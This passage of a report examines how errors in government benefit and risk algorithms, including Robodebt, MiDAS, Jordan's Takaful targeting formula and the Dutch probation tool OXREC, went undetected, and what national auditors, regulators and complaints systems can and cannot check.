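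In March 2017 a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report criticising the authority's treatment of the same parents. Over the next two years, a lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the wider scandal.

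For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, had contributed to the problem by accepting that the law required full repayment. It changed its interpretation in October 2019, and the tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and was still processing claims for larger losses.

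### How long each error lasted

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Machine learning to choose cases, fixed rules for repayment |
| Start | July 2015 | October 2013 | 2013 (risk model) |
| First known warning inside government | July 2014 on accuracy, November 2014 on legality | No dated memo is known, but the appeals backlog peaked in April 2015 | March 2017 |
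| Error becomes public | 2016 | 2015 | 2017 to 2019 |
| Stop | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 (full repayment), 2020 (risk model) |
| Delay from first warning to stop | 5 years 4 months, or 5 years from the warning on legality | 4 months from the peak of the backlog | 2 years 7 months to the end of full repayment |

The delays are not strictly comparable. Robodebt's delay includes about a year before the scheme started, when acting on the warnings could have prevented all the harm. The figure for MiDAS is probably too low, because judges must have begun to overturn its findings well before the backlog peaked, but the delay cannot be longer than the 22 months for which MiDAS made automatic decisions. In the Dutch case, officials may have raised concerns before 2017. Readers also cannot infer from three scandals how long such errors usually last, because errors that officials corrected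 quickly did not become scandals.

Complicated technology does not explain the delays. Robodebt's formula was a division anyone could check against the law, and a policy official saw the problem within a week. The Dutch model was harder to understand, but the rule that made small mistakes expensive was written in plain language.

### What 480 other incidents show

In all three cases, outsiders did much of the work of exposing the error. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) studied a broader set of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. The study left out scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that had little to do with monitoring. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%), while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawyers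 exposed the other 456.

The 5% is a poor estimate of how often organisations find their own errors, because the database contains only incidents that became public. An agency that finds and fixes a fault quickly will seldom appear in it. If organisations had found and quietly fixed another 500 errors, internal monitoring would have detected 524 of 980, or 53%. The database also omits errors that nobody has found, so it cannot show what share of all errors anyone discovers.

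Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also assessed how well organisations met the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems keep collecting and analysing performance data. They classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents (21 of 24) as at least partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the others (24 of 456).

Much of this difference is built into the method. To score how well an organisation had monitored its system, the researchers' software searched the reports for words about monitoring and also took account of how the incident had been detected. The researchers then compared the scores of internally and externally detected incidents. Because the method of detection had already affected the score, the two groups would tend to differ even if their reports mentioned monitoring equally often. The significance test rules out chance but not this overlap,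 which Mumtaz and colleagues do not discuss.

A second measure in the same study, based on NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, shows a much smaller difference. The framework covers responses to an incident as well as monitoring. Of the internally detected incidents, 95.8% scored well, compared with 58.1% of the others, a ratio of about 1.65. Part of this score also depends on evidence of monitoring, so even the smaller ratio may be too high. Organisations that look for errors plausibly also handle them better, but the 17-fold figure is not a sound estimate of how much better.

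The study is more useful on what happened after an incident. In 57.5% of cases the organisation recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Robodebt and MiDAS fit that description, although both ended before the period the study covers.

### Was the departure of experts the cause?

The loss of outside experts does not explain why errors in Australia's Robodebt scheme went uncorrected, because no such loss came first. Permanent staff designed the scheme, and many of them were still in senior posts when the public began to complain. The government had its own lawyers, an ombudsman and an appeals tribunal. In 2017 the department hired the consultancy PwC to help with problems in running the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the department paid the full contract price without receiving the final report.

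The Dutch tax authority also still employed people who understood its procedures, including the person who wrote the 2017 memo. In Michigan, contractors had built the system, but the agency had its own staff and received the judges' decisions. All three governments were far better equipped to investigate an error than a district benefit office with eight caseworkers.

So an agency can leave a serious error uncorrected for years even when nobody has left. The cases do not show that losing the implementing team is harmless, because none of them includes a comparison of an agency before and after the loss. Looking at where each warning stopped helps in judging the likely effect.

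An *ignored warning* reaches someone who could act on it but doesn't. An *absent warning* is never given, because nobody has noticed the error or put the evidence together. The cases also include people who noticed a problem and kept quiet.

| Possible warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The 2014 advice that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful | Ignored. Officials and ministers received it, and the scheme went ahead. |
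| The first reactions of two Social Services officials to the Robodebt plan | Kept quiet. One thought it laughable and the other wanted to swear, but neither told the department that was designing it. |
| The fraud findings that Michigan's judges overturned | Ignored, or never added up. The agency received every decision, but it is unclear when anyone looked at the total. |
| The Dutch lawyer's memo of March 2017 | Ignored. Managers did not follow it. |
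| The seasonal-wage error in the made-up benefit office | Absent. Each caseworker sees two odd refusals a month, and nobody compares them. |

Other Robodebt warnings seem to have stopped at lower levels. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level rulings on benefits. Without publication, a ruling that rejected averaging helped the one person in that case, but thousands of others with the same kind of debt might never hear of it.

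### What a departing team makes worse

When an implementing team leaves, it mainly increases the risk that nobody will warn of errors, because there may be nobody left to read the logs and investigate odd results. The 2014 warnings about Robodebt depended on a policy official who knew both the law and the proposed calculation. After the engineers leave, the benefit office may have people who know the allowance rules but nobody who knows how the system estimates income.

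The implementing team's departure has a less certain effect on whether warnings are ignored. Robodebt's officials had a strong reason to dismiss bad news because the government was counting on the savings. Keeping a team of engineers would not have removed that reason. Engineers might even defend a system they had built, so local staff could find it easier to criticise once the engineers had left. But a manager can dismiss a caseworker's unease more easily than an engineer's explanation of which calculation is wrong. No study appears to have tested which effect is larger.

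Even an agency that accepts a warning may be unable to fix the system. Just over ten years after MiDAS launched, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged in a reply to auditors that an ageing system and dependence on its vendor had affected its ability to make necessary changes. Michigan still had a vendor at that point, so an agency whose implementing team has left would probably have more trouble.

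Stopping the harm is easier than repairing the software. Michigan ended the automatic fraud decisions by giving them back to trained staff, and Australia paused Robodebt in January 2017, long before it accepted that the scheme was unlawful. Both steps were possible without a new model, but they required someone with the authority to give the order, and either enough staff to do the work by hand or a willingness to leave some of it undone. A later section discusses who should have that authority after a handover.

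The benefit office also has fewer outsiders to discover its errors. Robodebt's victims could turn to legal aid lawyers, members of parliament and a national press, and even with their help it took about three years from the first public criticism to stop the scheme. Those victims also knew they were affected because they received a demand for money, whereas the fruit picker who is wrongly refused a benefit may never realise that anything went wrong.

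## What happened when the World Bank financed algorithms for choosing who gets benefits?

Since 2019, Jordan's government has used a formula to choose which poor families get benefits, in a programme the World Bank helps finance. A family that the formula wrongly refuses is in the same position as the fruit picker, so a lot depends on what the government and the World Bank check.

The programme began as Takaful and is now the Unified Cash Transfer Program. The National Aid Fund, the government's benefits agency, runs it and pays poor households 40 to 136 dinars a month (about $56 to $192). It covered 25,000 households in 2019 and, according to an annual report summarised by The Jordan Times, 198,868 in 2025. It is unclear whether the formula involves AI, according to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the most detailed outside investigation. Checking the formula would involve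 much the same difficulties either way.

### How the formula ranks a household

Takaful's formula is modelled on the proxy means test, which governments use because many poor people work informally and have no payslips. To build one, statisticians usually start with a survey that records what families spend, along with facts such as their housing and cars. They find the weights that best predict spending from those facts, then apply the weights to applicants.

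Jordan has not published its weights, so the ones below are invented. Both families have three children and live on 250 dinars a month. Family B owns an old pickup, which it uses to fetch water, and it heats a badly insulated flat.

| Fact | Invented weight | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | | 300 | 300 |
| Three children | −15 each | −45 | −45 |
| Old car | +40 | 0 | +40 |
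| High electricity use | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Estimated income | | 255 | 325 |

If the money runs out at families with an estimate of 280, Family A gets the allowance and Family B does not. The weight for cars may be sound on average, since car owners are usually better off, but it is wrong for Family B, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal that.

Takaful screens applicants in two stages. The first checks basic conditions, such as whether the applicant is a Jordanian citizen and the household falls below the official poverty line. The second uses 57 indicators to rank the remaining households, and the Fund enrols the poorest first until it has filled every place. Most of the data come from the National Unified Registry, which draws on 37 government agencies. The cut-off depends on who else applies, unlike the fixed one in the made-up benefit office, so a family can lose its place because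 poorer families have applied.

In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 70% of applicants would have missed out however good the formula was.

The Fund did explain some of the indicators to Human Rights Watch. A family cannot qualify if it owns a car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) or more. An older car only lowers the family's chances. The value of a smaller business counts towards income, and each farm animal adds an assumed amount to that income. Using more water and electricity also makes a family look better off. Illness, a female head of household or a large number of children count in the family's favour.

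One rule can put false information into the ranking. Applicants must report an income of at least about 80% of their living expenses, and if that income is higher than the formula's estimate, the ranking uses it instead. Suppose a family spends 400 dinars a month, partly on credit, and the formula estimates its income at 250. If the family reports its expenses truthfully, it must claim an income of at least 320, even if it earns less, and the ranking then uses that figure.

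The Fund introduced the limit after an audit found many people declaring high expenses and no income, which was a reasonable concern. But ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their expenses so the form would go through. One of them, a laid-off pharmacist's assistant with four children, entered 300 dinars of income he did not have.

### What Human Rights Watch found

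Human Rights Watch did 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, including 36 with people or families who had applied for Takaful. It also read 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups, corresponded with the World Bank and met the Fund's leaders.

Several people believed they had lost the benefit because they owned something of little value. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, a woman whose family lost its payments in 2022 blamed the family's car, which they used to carry water and sometimes could not afford to fill with diesel. A tailor in Amman had borrowed 12,000 dinars to keep going and suspected that his failing shop had counted against him. Nearly everyone who discussed electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a national median of 300. Poor families may use more because their flats leak heat and their appliances are old.

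Some villagers had responded to the formula by changing the records. One activist in Burbaita had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name so that the neighbours would look poorer. The formula has therefore made the vehicle data less accurate, which will also affect anyone who later uses those data for another purpose.

These interviews are good evidence of how a mistake can arise, but not of how common mistakes are, because the sample was small and not random, and the applicants were mostly guessing why they were refused. A poor family might have missed out because of a bad weight in the algorithm, a wrong record or simply a shortage of places.

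The Fund replied that no single indicator excludes anyone, apart from the rules on newer cars and larger businesses, and that about 25% of the families it pays own a car. This shows that families with an old car can still get the benefit. Working out how much the car reduces their chances would also require knowing how many equally poor car owners the Fund turned down.

Human Rights Watch objects to ranking people by poverty at all, and wants benefits for everyone in certain groups, such as children and old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, under 1% of national income, and slightly over 2% by 2035. According to *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?*, an article from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, Human Rights Watch researcher Hiba Zayadin argued that even a technically perfect algorithm would do harm if the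 policy behind it was flawed. The World Bank supports universal protection as a long-term goal but regards targeting as a cost-effective use of a small budget. Better monitoring could show both sides how many poor families the present formula misses, but it could not settle that disagreement.

### How good is the evidence that the formula works?

The case for Takaful is stronger than the interviews alone suggest. The World Bank's *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project* (2022) reports simulations in which the formula was significantly better than the Fund's older method at including poor households and leaving out others. The Bank estimated that the programme lowered Jordan's poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points, and that using the new formula to allocate the older scheme's places would lower it by another 0.4 points at no extra cost. If these figures are roughly right,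 returning to the old method would have hurt poor families.

But the simulations used answers to a household survey from 2017–18, before Takaful existed, to calculate who would have qualified. Survey respondents had no reason to inflate their incomes to satisfy an online form or to put their cars in a neighbour's name. The formula could therefore do well on the survey and noticeably worse on the applications the Fund receives.

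Knowing that the formula beats an older method also doesn't tell us how many poor families it misses. Jordan's formula may do much better than the African tests that Aiken and colleagues studied, since it can draw on vehicle, employment and utility records. The Bank told Human Rights Watch that it was evaluating the formula with the Fund and expected to disclose the results in July 2023. In a fact sheet issued that year, the Bank said the government had developed the formula and revised it several times after assessments of its performance, but gave no error rates.

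Janz and Nimeh, in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact* (2025), used the registry's data to study the programme's short-term effects. They found that it improved employment among heads of household and children's school enrolment, but had little effect on income or possessions. One of their methods compares families just above and just below a cut-off, which is a good way to measure the effect of the money but does not show whether the formula put the right families on each side. Their work shows that researchers can examine such a programme without the government publishing every weight in the formula.

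### Who could check the ranking?

Several organisations had some part in supervising Takaful, and each could see a different piece of it.

| Who | What they could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A refused applicant | Whether the facts on the form were right | How much each fact counted |
| A home visitor | Whether the home matched the form | Whether a correct fact had a sensible weight |
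| The National Aid Fund | Every indicator and weight | Debts, help from relatives and other things outside its records |
| An independent verification agent | Whether families paid under the emergency schemes were eligible and got their money | Eligible families who got nothing |
| Jordan's Audit Bureau | Whether the Fund had met the loan's conditions | Errors that no condition covered |
| The World Bank | The formula's performance in simulations, and progress towards the loan's targets | Errors in real applications that the survey did not contain |

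The Fund refused to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it described as internal and "constantly changing". Secrecy did not stop villagers in Burbaita from working out that cars mattered and moving them, though it could plausibly make it harder for other applicants to adjust their answers. It also hid the weights from people who might have spotted a bad one.

In its technical description, the government divided poor households into ten layers, each with 100 sub-layers, for a total of 1,000 levels of poverty. Human Rights Watch consulted Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who could not tell from this description what kind of algorithm it was or whether people had set the weights by hand.

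Accounts differ on what applicants learned. The World Bank says that they can see their score and the reasons for their exclusion. Refused applicants said they received a message telling them only that they were "not among the poorest". One woman with four children applied again after the emergency payments ended and was refused three times. She appealed online, and the Fund upheld its decision without giving a reason. The explanations may have been on a part of the platform that applicants did not find, or the Fund may have added them later. Even seeing her score would not have shown her what had determined it.

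The Bank's own checks concentrated on delivery. Under the 2022 financing plan, about $708 million for the regular programme depended on Jordan meeting set conditions, and $397 million of that depended on how many households the Fund enrolled and paid. Another $60 million, about 8%, was for approving and applying a revised formula. This gave Jordan an incentive to improve the formula, but none of the listed conditions limited the share of poor families that the new version could miss.

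The project's progress indicators had the same gap. They covered households paid, digital payments, complaints answered on time (with a target of 80%) and beneficiaries' satisfaction (with a target of 90%). Families that the formula had wrongly refused were not beneficiaries, so nobody would have asked whether they were satisfied. The verification agent, who was appointed late, was also meant to check people who had been paid. The World Bank recognised that cash programmes can exclude vulnerable people and rated the social risks as substantial. To reduce those risks, it relied mainly on a better formula, help with applications and the complaints system.

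### What remains when the loan ends

The emergency project was due to close in December 2024. In September 2024, the Bank and the government agreed to extend it by 12 months, mainly to finish a single online entry point for five government services, according to the National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan (SEP)* (2025). The project supported 455,863 families, above its target of 400,000, according to a news item republished by the Italian Trade Agency. Like the Bank's ratings at project close, this figure measures what the project delivered and doesn't show who was left out.

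The Bank still works in Jordan, through a $400 million successor programme. In a draft summary, the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Systems Assessment (ESSA)* (2025) names the formula as a social risk, warning that benefits could be unequal if officials do not refine it accurately or apply it transparently. It asks the Ministry of Social Development to revise its complaints procedure by February 2026. In January 2026, Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reported that work on interim complaints arrangements had begun. The launch of a new social registry had been delayed from the end of 2025 to June 2026.

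The World Bank (2025) also expects 150,000 people to receive health insurance through an upgraded version of the formula. A family with a misleading car record could then lose both its allowance and its insurance, and each of the two agencies might take the other's decision as confirmation that the family was not poor.

Jordan's case therefore cannot show what happens after a lender leaves, but the loan's terms give some idea. They called for a final verification report on the emergency payments within three months of the last withdrawal of money for those payments. After that, the remaining checks are mostly Jordan's own: the Fund's home visits, its complaints system and the Audit Bureau's audits of the Fund's accounts. In 2025 the Fund surveyed 36,866 households in the field and, by its own account, fully addressed every complaint. It would be more useful to know how many of those visits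 changed a family's ranking, and whether the Fund had visited any families it had refused.

### Serbia's Social Card

Serbia's Social Card registry, which the World Bank also helped finance, checks people's records for discrepancies instead of ranking people. Since March 2022 it has combined data on benefit recipients from several government databases. When the records suggest that a household no longer qualifies, the software alerts a caseworker, who reviews the case and decides. The government presented the registry as a way to distribute help more fairly.

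In *Trapped by Automation* (2023), Amnesty International described people who had lost benefits after the registry drew on wrong or outdated data about them. It found that the system had particularly hurt Roma and people with disabilities. Having a caseworker make the decision protects families only if the caseworker has time to ask them about the record and feels free to disregard it.

An error of this kind should be easier for the family to notice than one in Jordan's ranking. Someone who already receives a benefit knows when it stops, and a particular record triggered the alert. If the office says which one, the person can bring a document to prove it wrong. A Jordanian applicant who ranks 130,000th for 120,000 places has no single record to dispute.

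### Why complaints are a poor detector

Jordan's complaints system received about 83,000 cases, including simple questions, between November 2020 and October 2021, and the World Bank reports that staff resolved 98.7% of them. About 100,000 appeals followed between January and October 2022. The call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, or roughly 100 calls per operator per working day.

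A high resolution rate means that people got an answer, but the answer may have been that the refusal stood. In Michigan, the informative figure was the share of challenged findings that judges upheld. The equivalent here would be the share of appeals that led the Fund to reverse a decision, broken down by cause. Without that figure, we can't tell from the 83,000 resolved cases whether the formula is good or bad.

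The number of complaints is no better a guide to wrongful refusals. Suppose the Fund refuses 10,000 families, 1,000 of them wrongly. Families cannot see how they compare with others, so assume that one in ten complains whether or not the refusal was a mistake. The Fund receives 1,000 complaints, of which 100 are justified. If the formula gets worse and 2,000 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong, the Fund still receives 1,000 complaints. It would have to investigate them to discover that 200 are now justified, and it still would not have heard from the other 1,800 wrongly refused families.

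People with a strong case may complain more often, which would make complaints somewhat more informative. But in Jordan, complaints seem to have risen in response to the Fund's decisions. They peaked in March 2021, the month after the Fund announced results, and the Fund attributed the large number of appeals in 2022 to tighter rules.

Many applicants did not know they could complain. In a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, 75% of respondents did not know they had a right to give feedback or complain about registration, and 67% had not heard of the helpline. Others knew they could complain but found it too difficult to do so. One man whose payments had stopped travelled to an office about ninety minutes from his home, found dozens of people ahead of him and gave up.

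Those who do get through can usually correct only the facts. According to the World Bank, applicants may complain if they think their data are wrong, and the Fund then checks the data and corrects any errors. This would help someone whose sold car is still in the registry, but not someone who owns the car on record and is poorer than it suggests.

It also does nothing about a rule that works as intended. The formula counts only a household's Jordanian members, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to a foreign husband's children. A mother of three who is married to a Syrian therefore counts as a household of one. When she appealed, there was no data to correct, and she recalled an employee telling her that her children were not Jordanian.

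A resident of one town told Human Rights Watch that people there had stopped applying after the programme turned down many of their acquaintances. Families who don't apply do not appear in the ranking, the appeals or the satisfaction survey, so the Fund would have to look for them.

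## Can national auditors and other local bodies check an AI system?

Almost every country has a *supreme audit institution*, an independent national auditor of public spending and administration. One example is Jordan's Audit Bureau, which checks whether the National Aid Fund has met the World Bank's loan conditions. These institutions remain after a donor's project ends, so they are obvious candidates to check the systems the donor paid for.

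OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* summarises the common principles that national auditors set out in the Mexico Declaration of 2007. An auditor should be able to see any information it needs, choose what to audit, publish what it finds, and check later whether anyone acted on its recommendations. A benefit office that turned away researchers would normally have to open its files to the national auditor. But an auditor can usually only recommend changes, not order them. Its right of access may also cover only the public body, and not a private provider that owns the model and wants to protect its methods.

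### How an algorithm audit works

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "algorithm audit" can mean either an organisation's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. An independent audit of the benefit office's system might have six parts.

| Part | What the auditor does | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
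| Inventory | Lists every system the office uses and the decisions it affects | A second tool that the charity installed and nobody recorded |
| Documents | Reads the contract, the design and past test results | Nobody has the job of checking the income estimates |
| Data and code | Compares the installed program with the written rules | The program still applies the income limit from the launch year |
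| Rerun | Puts past applications through a copy of the system, or recalculates the results separately | Recommendations that differ from what the rules require |
| Groups | Compares refusals and errors between, say, seasonal and permanent workers | The office refuses fruit pickers more often than other people with the same yearly income |
| Access and changes | Checks who has an account and who approved each change | An engineer who left last year can still alter the rules |

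A financial auditor could do the inventory, the document review and the access check. Rerunning the system takes more skill, and may be impossible if it uses a rented language model, because the provider may have retired the version that produced last year's recommendations. Comparing groups requires data on people's actual circumstances as well as statistics, because a village with more refusals may simply be richer.

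The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom jointly wrote a guide for auditors, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. According to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, it was the first internationally agreed guide of its kind and drew on pilot audits as well as research. The guide lists audit topics by risk, gives methods for testing each one, and includes a spreadsheet for working through the audit. According to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, auditors need some knowledge of quantitative methods to use the guide, but no expertise in machine learning.

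That makes it usable by a fairly small audit office, though it is based on limited practical experience. The UK's National Audit Office remarked in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not coming across many machine learning models in the decisions it audited.

### What the Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit has published an unusually full record of such audits. The government had no set of basic requirements, so the court developed one and described it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The requirements cover four areas: governance (who is responsible for what), the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as passwords, access rights and the approval of changes. Each area includes ethical questions. The requirements apply to simple rules as well as to machine learning.

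The Court then tested nine algorithms that government bodies were using, and reported the results in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three met all the basic requirements. A companion summary, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), names them.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether an applicant is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
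| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
| Enterprise agency | Helps decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |
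| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Several failures, including no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreigner has already registered | Several failures, including no agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |
| Identity data office | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Several failures, including no agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |

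The Court chose algorithms that posed a high risk or affected many people, so six failures in nine is not an estimate of the failure rate among government algorithms in general. The driver testing office's result suggests that an agency can meet the requirements even when its algorithm makes serious decisions about people's lives.

Six of the nine organisations did not know which members of staff had access to the algorithm and its data. A handover is likely to create this kind of fault, which an auditor can find by comparing a list of accounts with a list of current employees. The migration directorate and the identity data office had both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms. The identity office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged photographs correctly, which the Court warned could lead to discrimination. Both organisations could at least question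 a supplier, whereas the benefit office might have nobody to ask if it could not verify its algorithm after its engineers left.

An algorithm can pass an audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit and still give wrong answers, because the auditors assess how well its risks are controlled. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by two of the Court's auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, describes the process. The auditors use documents and interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rate the remaining risk. An ineffective control means high risk unless the context or another safeguard justifies a lower rating. Finally, they decide whether the algorithm complies with the Court's audit framework and, if not, whether to record a shortcoming against the minister. An agency can therefore fail because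 it has no evidence that it controls a risk, even if nobody has found a wrong decision.

The state secretary for digitisation responded to the 2022 audit at once, but the Court called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The Court has audited algorithms every year since then. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen are auditors describing the effect of their own work, so they are not neutral. They report that agencies have greatly improved their records of how they process personal data, though one was trying to complete more than fifty privacy assessments with a small team.

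For the Court's inventory, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had stopped using. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms, so an auditor relying on the register would have missed nearly all of them. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals. They had stopped using 141 systems, even though they said 82 of these had worked as well as expected or better. One reason was a lack of capacity to develop them further, which resembles Heeks's sustainability failure, although this government is one of the world's richer ones.

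In *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its audit of the justice ministry for 2025, the Court examined iTrechter, police software that searches data from roadside cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. It checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or in part. For example, no search profile may run for more than a year, which forces someone to reconsider it. But the police team in the audit did not record what happened after the software flagged a car, so nobody could say how many alerts officers had followed up or how many had led to anything. The software was also out of date, few people could administer it, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

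The auditors did not need to know which drivers were criminals to discover this. An audit of controls can show within weeks that an agency is not measuring its system's results, but finding its errors may take much longer.

### A fault that was visible only in the installed software

Some errors can be found only by examining the program itself. The Dutch probation service uses a formula named OXREC to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within two years. It uses the formula in about 44,000 cases a year, and judges see the resulting reports, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Outside researchers built the formula from data on Swedish prisoners. In 2018 the developer tested it on Dutch cases, found its estimates too high and lowered them all. The service began using it that year.

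The justice ministry's inspectorate examined the service in 2025 and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). Its inspectors compared the program code, its version history and the design documents with the intended formula. The software used the formula for prisoners on people outside prison and vice versa, so it rated prisoners as less risky than intended and everyone else as more risky. The weight for drug problems in the general formula was 0.512 instead of 0.571. The version history showed that these faults had been there from the first day.

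The inspectors then ran all the possible answers through the calculation twice, once with the faults and once without. These faults also included flaws in the method, such as the software treating every person as free of severe mental illness.

| Risk category the software gave | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the intended calculation | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
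| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Dutch News reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", and the inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), gives a figure of about a quarter of recommendations. Both descriptions are imprecise, because the table compares the faulty calculation with the intended one and does not show how often either correctly predicted what people did. The table also covers possible combinations of answers, which may not be equally common among real people. The inspectorate did not examine how much the scores had changed the service's advice or judges' decisions.

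The fault lasted about seven years in a national service. The formula had been scientifically validated, but nobody appears to have checked that the service's software contained the same formula. The inspectors' work was not especially advanced, since OXREC has 13 inputs and is described in published research. An auditor could use a spreadsheet to calculate the right scores for a few dozen invented people and compare them with the software's scores. The same test would suit the benefit office if its system used fixed weights and the engineers had left a written copy of them.

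### Auditors' capacity where donors pay for the systems

The Dutch audits depended on teams that combined legal, privacy, IT and modelling skills, and on agencies that gave them what they asked for. Many national auditors lack both the skills and the cooperation. INTOSAI, the international organisation of supreme audit institutions, surveyed 166 of them in 2023. According to the OECD, which republished the results in 2026, about 45% reported full access to the information they needed, compared with 70% in 2017. About a fifth of the institutions in Asia, the Arab countries, the Caribbean and French-speaking Africa reported constraints on access.

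Money and staff are also often outside the auditor's control. In the same survey, 44% of audit institutions reported interference in their budgets, such as cuts or late payment, and 74% had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry. In a 2021 World Bank index, only 22 of 118 countries fully met the standard for the auditor's control over staffing. An auditor who needs a ministry's approval to hire may struggle to recruit a data scientist. In the survey, 14% of institutions also had no freedom to publish their findings, and institutions published 69% of their reports on average, down from 77% in 2020.

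*Advancing SAI Independence Through the AFROSAI-E Model Public Audit Act* (Loubser, Wentzel and Kandoro) reports that some African governments have tried to limit auditors' authority or interfered with the tenure of auditors general. An auditor in that position may hesitate to criticise a benefits system the president has just launched.

Training in technology has reached a modest number of people. IDI (2026), INTOSAI's development arm, reports that 56 auditors have completed its course for technology audit leaders. Twenty institutions have drawn up plans for technology audits, and 21 have issued reports on how to improve their government's use of technology, against IDI's target of 25. Those 21 are equal to about one in eight of the institutions in the 2023 survey, although others, such as the Dutch, audit technology without IDI's help. A similar IDI programme on adapting to climate change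 supported 287 auditors and has led to reports from 41 institutions, so training auditors through a joint audit can work on a larger scale.

The 21 reports cover government technology in general, and IDI does not say how many concern AI. Some of the training is about using technology to carry out audits. Learning to search invoices with AI, for example, does not teach an auditor how to test a ministry's eligibility model. IDI gave one of its awards to a Costa Rican auditor for a study of basic services in mid-sized cities, which it praised for using technology as an audit method. Its 2025 webinar, with 400 participants, was about using AI in audits. IDI had planned to design a separate programme for technology auditors in 2025, but merged it into a new one on audit technology and AI, with a new design in 2026.

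In English-speaking Africa, recent work has concentrated on government accounting systems. In December 2025, AFROSAI-E, a regional body with 26 member institutions, brought together financial and IT auditors from Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They worked on the SAP software their governments use to manage public money, including its security and how to check whether agencies had acted on earlier recommendations (AFROSAI-E, 2025). Outlook Business' *INTOSAI Adopts Cybersecurity, Remote Audits Work Plan for 2026-28* reports that INTOSAI's IT audit group plans to focus on cybersecurity and remote audits over those three years.

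These skills cover more of an algorithm audit than it might seem. Someone who can check who has access to a payment system, and who approved the last change to it, can do the same for an AI tool. Those checks would have been enough to find the most common fault identified in the Dutch audit. They would not show whether a model treats herding families worse than farmers, and an auditor in Lilongwe or Lusaka would probably need help from a university or another country's audit office to test that.

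A national auditor may also never examine a small system. The benefit office serves one district, and its software may cost less than a road contract. Local auditors can sometimes fill the gap, but only in cities that have their own audit office. In 2021 Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned that the city's model for predicting welfare fraud might be using characteristics such as gender and neighbourhood. When a member of parliament asked about algorithms in local government, the responsible minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because such matters were for the municipalities, according to Compact, a Dutch professional journal.

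### What regulators, researchers and journalists can see

Data protection authorities can require an agency to explain how it uses personal data. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the data protection authority ruled the model's use of citizenship unlawful. The EDPB's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) shows such authorities how to audit a machine learning system stage by stage. But their legal concern is personal data, and a system could handle everyone's data lawfully and still refuse poor families because its income limit is out of date.

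Local bodies are also short of capacity. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported a warning from the Dutch data protection authority (AP) that government agencies were still widely using "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate. In 2026 the AP asked the new government to invest in regulators' capacity. It added that smaller organisations fall behind more often because they have little capacity left to control AI once they have started using it.

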